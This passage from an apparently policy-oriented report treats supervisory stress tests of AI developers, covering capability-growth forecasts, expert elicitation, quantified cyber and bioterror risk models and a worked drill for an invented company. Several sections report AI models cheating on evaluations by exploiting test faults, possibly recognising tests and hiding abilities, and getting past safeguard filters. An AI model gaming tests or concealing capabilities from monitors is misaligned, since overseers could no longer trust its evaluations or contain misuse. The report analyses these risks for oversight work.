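Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an attack would take an expert 20 hours and a model has a horizon of 2.5 hours. If the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its horizon, k is 0.86 and the model has a 14 per cent chance of completing the attack. The table shows how that chance would change in a year at different published rates.

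| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in horizon in a year | Success rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 29% |
| METR, software tasks since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 34% |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 43% |
| AISI's reading of METR's data since late 2024 | 4 months | 8 times | 50% |
| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 66% |

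A supervisor who kept using last year's 14 per cent would understate the new rate by a factor of between two and about five. The error would be smaller for an easy attack. If the model already succeeded 86 per cent of the time, eightfold growth would raise the rate only to 97 per cent. Old results are therefore most misleading for attacks that models are just becoming able to carry out, which are also the attacks most likely to interest scenario writers.

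Bank scenarios cover much longer periods. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario, unemployment rises over six to eight quarters. The fall in house prices in 2008 is still a reasonable guide to how far they could fall now. Over eight quarters, the task horizon would grow by a factor of 64 if it doubled every four months, and by a factor of about 290 if it doubled every 89 days. Neither figure should be trusted, but assuming that models stay the same for two years would be a worse mistake.

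A scenario for an AI developer can avoid much of this problem by covering a weekend instead of two years. The supervisor then needs to know what models can do on that weekend. For most of the rates in the table, repeating the key tests every three or four months would keep the measured horizon within about a factor of two of the current one. For longer scenarios, the supervisor could specify a path for the model's success rate, as bank supervisors do for unemployment, and run the scenario with both slow and fast progress.

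The supervisor would also need to test models the public has not seen. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A supervisor with legal powers could use that evidence in a scenario without publishing it.

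Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so criminals may get an ability later than the company's own staff. A result from a closed model in January could therefore support a scenario about freely available models in the summer. However, AISI warns that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Doubts about the latest measurements

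The 89-day estimate depends partly on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means horizons grew about 10-fold a year instead of 17-fold. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in these times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

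The tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

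Cheating makes some test results almost meaningless. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how it treats these attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A supervisor could count cheating as failure when estimating how well a model does assigned work, but in a scenario about agents that escape from a test, the cheating is the relevant behaviour.

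METR released a newer set of results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say progress is getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

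Critics argue that the original tasks exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents and few penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks there and that the gap is growing.

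These objections are strong against using the horizon to predict when AI will replace researchers. They matter less for some attacks, because a program can check whether a stolen password works, and a criminal who attacks thousands of poorly defended targets can fail many times and still succeed. An attack on a well-defended bank is more like the work Naam describes, since the bank reacts and one mistake can end the attempt. The supervisor should therefore rely on the horizon more in the clinic scenario than in one about a bank.

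### Whether tests understate what models can do

A low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to compare results over time. It allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, and the strongest models were still improving at that limit. Better tools around the model can also raise the score.

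A supervisor can partly address this by matching the test budget to the attacker. A scenario about a teenager with a stolen credit card could use results from a small token limit, while one about a foreign intelligence service should use the largest budget available and assume the model's true ability is somewhat higher. Any company that submits a test result should also state the budget and tools it used, because otherwise it could make a model look safer by testing it on a small budget.

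A harder objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might hide an ability or avoid harmful behaviour that it would engage in elsewhere. Such recognition is plausible, since an agent that AISI ran in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

In tests for misuse, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a problem mainly when its score is low. A model that takes over a simulated network without cheating has demonstrated the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, testers can train it further on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. A large jump may mean the model already had the ability, though the training may also have taught it something new. Researchers can also make tests more like ordinary use, examine the model's internal activity, or compare its test results with records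 of what it does for customers.

These replies are less convincing for agents that cause harm without instructions, because a model might pass a test because it is safe or because it behaves well when it expects to be watched. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, but a supervisor can write a scenario that doesn't assume the test result is right. The organisers of a drill can assume that the agent hid an ability during testing, then see whether staff notice the ability in use and can still cut off the agent's access.

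## Expert estimates and quantified risk models

In the clinic scenario, capability tests can provide a success rate, but not the number of criminals, how often they try or how much harm each success does. The incident record is also a poor source for these figures, so researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists, along with how uncertain each estimate is.

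### How to ask for a number

Organisers start by defining the event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked about a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people would deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The baseline figures are 0.3 per cent a year for the first event and 0.15 per cent a year for the second, but they are not directly comparable because the events differ.

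Organisers then ask each expert for quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the 95th, so the range between them is a 90 per cent interval. People tend to make these intervals too narrow. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to reduce this bias by letting experts choose their own range. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies inside the range. If someone is only 70 per cent confident in a range, the organisers can widen it to a 90 per cent interval before combining it with the others.

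Many studies use Delphi rounds, in which experts answer questions alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to sway everyone else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three rounds to estimate how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk might be over five years. It gave experts a detailed description of each level of severity so that they would judge harms by the same standard. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

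Agreement after several rounds is weak evidence of accuracy, because people may simply move towards the group. Organisers can check accuracy better by including questions whose answers they already know. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by how well they do on these "seed" questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 seed answers should fall inside the expert's 90 per cent intervals. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

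| Seed answers outside the expert's 90% intervals, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

(The table assumes that the answers fall evenly on either side of the expert's middle estimates.) The organisers multiply this score by another that rewards narrow intervals, and they give no weight to experts below a chosen cut-off. A confident expert who is often wrong therefore gets almost no weight. The method's weakness is the choice of seed questions, because someone who knows how much ransom criminals collected last year may have no special insight into what criminals could do with next year's models.

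The AI studies below mostly report medians or give every expert equal weight. Parry and colleagues, however, used something close to Cooke's check, scoring 77 forecasters on 12 questions with known answers and looking separately at the best 15. Those 15 gave a median estimate of 0.18 per cent for the yearly risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole group.

The method of combining answers can matter more than any of this. If five experts put a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent and the mean is 2.3 per cent. Real panels can be just as divided. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. A supervisor should ask to see the spread of estimates as well as the median.

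### What experts got wrong about AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the largest survey on AI and biological weapons, published as *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The researchers asked them about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

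| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts surveyed thought that AI would not match top virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they had expected.

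The experts' answers are weak evidence about the current risk, which they put at about 1.5 per cent a year if taken literally. Someone who expected this score in the 2030s was probably imagining a 2030s AI with many other abilities that would help a terrorist. A model that reaches the score early, without those abilities, may be less dangerous than the one the expert imagined. An organiser can reduce this problem by describing what the model still can't do.

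Experts made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. Parry and colleagues, also at FRI, asked forecasters to predict the result of the trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
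| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually about politics and world events. They came closest to the actual success rates, while the virologists were furthest away, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But a scenario writer may care more about uplift, and dividing each group's median prediction with AI by its median without AI gives a different ranking. The virologists' predictions imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.3, and the superforecasters' predictions imply that it doubles the rate. The trial was too small to rule out either figure. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single result.

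Experts underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner with laboratory work. Both errors concern the link between test scores and practical ability, which most estimates of AI risk depend on.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the result of the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Forecasters also said that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would raise their median from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, which is much less than a fivefold increase. The smaller increase is reasonable because help for beginners does little to change the danger from laboratory accidents or government weapons programmes. A supervisor who multiplied the whole risk by the uplift in a trial would probably exaggerate the effect.

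### Multiplying uncertain estimates

A simple risk model for a crime multiplies four quantities:

Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

The table applies this to criminals who attack small clinics, using invented figures. The upper bound of each factor's 90 per cent interval is ten times the lower bound.

| Factor | Middle estimate | 90% interval |
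|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 32 to 316 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 3.2 to 32 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 1.6% to 16% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $63,000 to $632,000 |
| Yearly harm | $10 million | $1 million to $100 million |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives $10 million. To find the interval, suppose the factors are independent and each has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 90 per cent interval covers 3.29 standard deviations (σ) of that curve, so for each factor:

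σ = ln 10 ÷ 3.29 = 0.70

The variances of independent logarithms add up. For the product of all four:

σ = √(4 × 0.70²) = 1.40

Top of the interval ÷ bottom = e^(3.29 × 1.40) = 100

The interval for yearly harm therefore spans a factor of 100. Multiplying the four lowest values and the four highest values would give an interval spanning a factor of 10,000, but independent errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If the errors do tend to point the same way, the interval spans more than a factor of 100. For example, an expert who overrates hackers may overestimate how many there are, how often they attack and how often they succeed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of factors, the interval spans a factor of about 1,450.

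The $10 million is also a median, while expected harm is an average, which here is $27 million because the possible losses extend much further above the median than below it. The worst 5 per cent of cases, in which harm exceeds $100 million, account for about 40 per cent of that average. An expert who gives little thought to extreme cases could therefore estimate the median sensibly and still badly understate expected harm.

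A comparison of harm before and after AI can be much more precise. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, and the 90 per cent interval for this multiplier runs from 1.4 to 2.8. Writing N for actors, A for attempts, p for the chance of success and H for harm:

Harm with AI ÷ harm without AI = (N × A × 2p × H) ÷ (N × A × p × H) = 2

Everything except the multiplier cancels, so the interval for the ratio is also 1.4 to 2.8. The interval for yearly harm with AI is about $2 million to $205 million, which overlaps almost completely with the interval without it. This overlap does not show that AI made no difference, because the number of criminals, however uncertain, is the same in both calculations. If AI changed all four factors, each by an equally uncertain and independent multiplier, the interval for the ratio would span a factor of four, still far less than 100.

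The ratio is most useful for comparing models or safeguards. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because doubling from $1 million matters much less than doubling from $100 million.

Righetti's model of bioterrorism has the same pattern. He estimates how many people have the relevant training, what shares could make a virus, would escape detection and would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposes that AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. Under that assumption, the central estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent interval 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 per cent (0.15 to 13), though the intervals overlap heavily.

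That sevenfold increase is more stable than either absolute figure because the two figures share some of the most uncertain inputs, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. It still depends on judgements that no laboratory trial could check, such as Righetti's assumption that science graduates would be twice as likely to try.

### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built the most detailed public models of cyber misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes nine of them, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best-resourced state hackers. Each model uses the four factors above. It breaks down the chance of success by attack step, such as getting into the network or moving between machines, and assumes the attacker must complete every step.

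The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To estimate how the factors would change with better models, they used two sets of tests, one of 40 security puzzles and another of 40 real software flaws. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a ransomware gang is to get into a small company's network with a model that can solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly losses. Each draw used the same expert's values for every factor, so that the expert's general optimism or pessimism carried through to the result.

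Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts.

For the ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth, but a supervisor should be wary of AI-generated estimates that are consistently lower than people's, especially if the developer under examination supplied them.

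In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in late 2025 increased expected losses, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the AI estimator predicted that the tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can reduce expected harm even if the middle estimates stay the same. In the clinic example, narrowing each factor's interval from a factor of ten to a factor of three would cut expected harm from $27 million to $12.5 million. The apparent fall in risk may therefore be partly an artifact of the estimation method.

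No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models. A developer that measures only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed could miss a rise in the number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the model and that defenders don't respond. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. A supervisor could estimate this factor from safeguard tests and drills, which would connect the developer's performance to the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

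### Using an earlier period to estimate willingness

The number of people willing to attack is one of the hardest inputs to estimate. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found some historical evidence. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. The earlier period suggests that plenty of people would release worms if AI made them easy to write again.

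The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya provide evidence about attackers' ability. Both used powerful attack tools leaked from the US National Security Agency in April of that year, and attackers had deployed both within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti infer that making such tools is the main obstacle to attacks of this kind. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

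Working with FRI, they asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such tools within three months. The default scenario assumed an open-weight model with no safeguards. The median estimated chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave. Respondents disagreed most about whether states would be willing to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level hackers already were. A supervisor could use these disagreements to decide what to investigate next.

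The median expert expected AI to reach this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, but they do not claim that models have already reached the ability, partly because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote.

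Experts expected the virology ability years later than it arrived, and their dates for these attack tools may also prove too late. A supervisor should therefore not rely on experts to say when a danger will arrive. It is safer to ask how much harm would follow if models could do a specified thing, and to test regularly whether they can. The answers will still need updating, but faster progress will not make them obsolete as quickly as it would a predicted date.

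### Whether the numbers help

People who favour quantified models argue that numbers make assumptions easier to challenge. A security specialist can dispute a developer's claim that AI raises the chance of a break-in from 5 to 6 per cent, but nobody can say exactly what would disprove a claim that its AI model does not "significantly" increase the risk of ransomware. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a risk model predicting a tenfold rise in damage would need revising if damage hardly changed. They also want regulators to set limits on risk itself, as in aviation, where the American regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

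Predictions about common crimes are easier to check than predictions about rare disasters. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.3 per cent, a decade without one has a probability of 97 per cent. If the chance is 1.5 per cent, the probability is still 86 per cent, so ten years without an epidemic would barely distinguish the two estimates. Predictions about common crimes are still difficult to check. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that estimates of current cybercrime costs vary widely. A real doubling of those costs could be smaller than the gap between two published totals.

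Critics say that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological weapons and found it immature, often speculative and limited in its methods and transparency. It argues that assessing the risk with confidence requires both a sound account of how AI would increase it and a robust way to test that account. An elaborate model can provide a sound account without a way to test it. Some scenarios also require estimates far beyond anything on record. Matthew van der Merwe's study of the American power grid, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, concerns a blackout roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

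A model that multiplies fixed factors misses two other reactions besides attackers adapting to defences. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up, and their victims will spend more on security. Experts might allow for these reactions if asked directly for total yearly damage, though each could then be imagining a different attack. Halstead and Righetti used both methods, which seems the best approach when time allows. A large difference between the answers would be a sign that the model had left out something important.

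Nuclear power offers some support to each side. In 1975 a large American study estimated the risk of a reactor accident by multiplying the chances of many small failures. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a minor fault and a series of operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had given much more attention to accidents of this kind than regulators had. The criticism of its totals was fair, but its comparison of the ways a reactor could fail was valuable. Nuclear engineers also had records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist yet for AI safeguards.

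Some researchers prefer bands to exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, places likelihood and severity in bands that each cover whole orders of magnitude. It multiplies the chance that an ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can hide an improvement. A safeguard that cuts a risk from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent might leave it in the same band, so the developer would get no credit for the reduction.

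The critics are most persuasive when a decision depends on a single total. Righetti converts his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year into roughly $100 billion, which he takes as the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The median estimates from his model's 11 reviewers imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or $50 billion at the same rate. Only his central estimate would reach the threshold, although he and the reviewers broadly agree about the risk and all their intervals are very wide. A supervisor who used such a threshold as a pass mark would need more precision than these estimates provide. The models are better suited to ranking safeguards and finding the assumptions that matter most.

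## A worked stress test of one AI developer

Fenwick AI is an invented company that sells access to a powerful general-purpose model and is about to release a stronger one. A supervisor wants to know what would happen if criminals used the new model to attack small clinics while one of Fenwick's safeguards was working badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly applies an imagined oversight law to a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. All figures about Fenwick, its attackers and their victims are illustrative.

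### The story

The supervisor starts from a real case in which a criminal used Anthropic's Claude model to extort at least 17 organisations in 2025. The scenario keeps the motive and the use of a commercial model but replaces the lone criminal with a group using Fenwick's next model.

Fenwick has three safeguards against this kind of misuse. A filter blocks harmful requests, a monitor checks each account's activity for suspicious patterns, and staff on call read the monitor's alerts and can suspend accounts. In Fenwick's own tests, the filter stops 90 per cent of attacks. The scenario assumes that the group has found a way to get half of its attacks past the filter.

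The group works through a scenario in which someone has stolen the account of a company that sells booking software. If Fenwick suspends the account, it would also cut off an innocent business, so the decision is harder than it would be for a criminal's own account.

### What Fenwick must supply

The supervisor needs the results of cyber tests on the current and new models, along with the budget and tools the testers used. It also needs a list of every place the models run, including at any cloud companies that resell them, because Fenwick can't switch off a copy it has lost track of.

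Fenwick's staff rota, its rules on who may suspend which accounts, and any contracts that limit suspension will show who is supposed to decide. Finally, for every account that Fenwick closed for serious misuse in the past year, the supervisor asks when the misuse began, when the monitor raised an alert and when staff acted. The supervisor can use these records to check whether the drill is realistic.

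### The drill

The drill begins at six o'clock on a Friday evening. Organisers use real Fenwick accounts to attack imitation clinics on an isolated network, so the monitor receives realistic activity and nobody gets hurt. Two executives and an engineer know about the drill, and any of them can stop it. The engineer weakens the filter on the organisers' accounts until it lets half the attacks through. When Fenwick suspends the first account, the organisers immediately return with another stolen business account.

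| Stage | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| From the first attack to an alert | 30 hours | 14 hours |
| From the alert until someone reads it | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| From reading the alert to a decision | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| From the decision to cutting off access | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Containment takes 72 hours. Detection takes 44 of them, and staff spend another 18 waiting for a decision. Fenwick's rules let the engineer on call suspend a personal account, but only the head of safety can suspend a business customer. She is on a long flight, and her deputy does not know whether he can decide for her. When the group returns with a new account, he is unsure whether her earlier approval covers it.

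Real companies also leave this unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, found that safety frameworks sometimes do not make clear who has the authority to decide. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of the executives. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND is concerned with AI systems that escape control, but staff dealing with a criminal customer also need to know when to treat an alert as an emergency.

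The organisers should also record the harm Fenwick's response causes, such as how many clinics lose their booking system. Otherwise Fenwick could achieve an excellent response time by suspending every customer who does anything unusual.

### From hours to harm

The drill measures how long the attack lasts. To estimate what the attack would do in that time, the supervisor needs other evidence, some of it much weaker.

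| Input | Illustrative figure | Source of a real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the group starts each day | 100 | Judgement |
| Share that get past the filter | 50% | Judgement, because the scenario assumes a failure |
| Chance that the model can complete an attack | 23% | Tests of the current model, extended by one doubling |
| Share that get past the clinics' own defences | 50% | Judgement |
| Time before containment | 3 days | The drill |
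| Cost per clinic | $200,000 | Records of past attacks |

Multiplying the first five gives the number of clinics harmed:

100 × 0.5 × 0.23 × 0.5 × 3 ≈ 17

The total cost is about $3.5 million. The inputs are invented, so the match with the 17 organisations in the real case is a coincidence and not evidence that the inputs are right.

The 23 per cent comes from the task-horizon curve, again assuming an attack that would take an expert 20 hours and a current model with a 2.5-hour horizon. The new model might be one or two doublings ahead, or four to eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

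| Model | Chance of completing an attack | Clinics harmed in 72 hours | Time until the group has harmed five clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 14% | 11 | 34 hours |
| One doubling ahead | 23% | 17 | 21 hours |
| Two doublings ahead | 36% | 27 | 14 hours |

The weakest input is the number of attacks, because nobody can observe what a future criminal group will attempt. At 20 attacks a day, the group would harm three or four clinics, and at 500 it would harm about 87. A supervisor should therefore put little trust in the $3.5 million figure.

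The value of a repair depends much less on this guess. If Fenwick let the engineer on call suspend any account for 12 hours pending review, each decision might take one hour. Containment would then take 56 hours and harm would fall by 22 per cent, whether the group started 20 attacks a day or 500. This calculation ignores the possibility that a busier group would trigger the monitor sooner. The change costs almost nothing, so Fenwick should make it without waiting for a better estimate.

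The detection time is a measurement, but one drill provides very little data. Suppose the monitor has the same chance of raising an alert in every hour of an attack. A single alert after 30 hours then gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 585 hours for the average detection time. Fenwick can get a better estimate by running the monitor on 100 simulated attacks, without involving the staff on call. If those alerts also took 30 hours on average, the interval would narrow to 26 to 36 hours.

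### Starting from severe harm

The supervisor then runs a reverse test. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that reverse tests matter most when analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which it describes as normal for AI agents.

For Fenwick, the test starts from $1 billion of damage, the figure in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe. At $200,000 of damage per clinic, the group would have to harm 5,000 clinics, which would take more than two years at the rate in the main scenario. The testers therefore look for a way to harm thousands of clinics at once, and find a company that supplies record-keeping software to 5,000 of them.

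Suppose that one in every 100 attacks targets this supplier. The attack would take an expert 80 hours, so the new model has an 8.4 per cent chance of completing it, and the supplier's defences let through only one attack in five. Over the same three days, the chance of a successful attack is about:

3 × 0.5 × 0.084 × 0.2 = 2.5%

Multiplying by $1 billion gives an expected loss of $25 million, about seven times the loss from all the attacks on individual clinics. A supervisor who ran only the main scenario would have missed most of the expected loss.

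The supplier attack also calls for different repairs. In the main scenario, every hour of delay harms more clinics, so a faster response always helps. But once the group has broken into the supplier, closing the group's account may achieve nothing. Fenwick would do better to have the monitor raise an urgent alert at the first sign of interest in a widely used supplier, and to know whom to call there.

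### What could take the place of capital

In a September 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), Michael Barr listed the parts of the 2009 bank test, including estimated losses, a capital target for each bank and a judgement of each bank's planning. Fenwick's test can produce a rough estimate of losses and a judgement of its management, but it cannot produce an equivalent of the capital target, because there is nothing Fenwick could hold in reserve to make up for a bad result.

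Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes "safety buffers" to fill this gap. A model that could do more damage would need more testing, more audits and tighter limits on its use. The potential for damage is:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A separate measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

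A supervisor could use these measures to decide which developers to test first, but they are a poor substitute for capital because Fenwick can't pay a clinic with hours of testing. The scores would also be easy to manipulate, since rating a model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 halves its compute-at-risk. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and would make companies publish both their own score and the standard one. Bank regulators use a similar check. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets can't count for less than 72.5 per cent of the standard figure.

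Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several respects. No accounting rule lets an auditor check an AI model's capability as they would a balance sheet, and no market continually reprices a developer's risk. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread.

### Four possible pass marks

Without capital, the supervisor has to choose something else for Fenwick to keep above a minimum.

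| Pass mark | Fenwick's result | What it would fail to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Response time: containment within 21 hours | Fails, at 72 hours | Harm that happens all at once; misuse that nobody detects |
| Spare safeguards: two independent ones left after any one fails | Fails, with one | Weaknesses that safeguards share; slow staff |
| Ability to suspend: the whole model off within 12 hours | Passes, at 4 hours | Stolen weights; managers who are unwilling to use the power |
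| Money: reserves or insurance that cover the loss | Passes easily | Bad controls at a rich company; harm that money can't repair |

The supervisor can justify a limit on response time by first deciding how much harm to tolerate. If it tolerates harm to at most five clinics, Fenwick has 21 hours to respond with the new model, but 14 if the model is another doubling ahead. The supervisor would do better to fix the number of clinics in the rules and recalculate the hours for each model. The choice of five clinics is still a political judgement, and the number of attacks is a guess.

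Counting safeguards can overstate protection because some depend on others. The staff on call act only when the monitor alerts them, so if the filter fails and the monitor misses the attack, the staff add nothing. Safeguards can also fail for the same reason, for instance if the filter and the monitor use the same underlying model. If each fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. If half of each one's failures have a common cause, both fail together about 5 per cent of the time.

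The ability to suspend a model is the closest thing an AI developer has to capital, because it helps against many kinds of misuse, including kinds nobody predicted. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they could roll back a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had tested this in the past year. In a comment to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it can "rapidly" roll back models globally and restrict what they can do. A supervisor would want OpenAI to state how many hours this takes and prove it with a drill.

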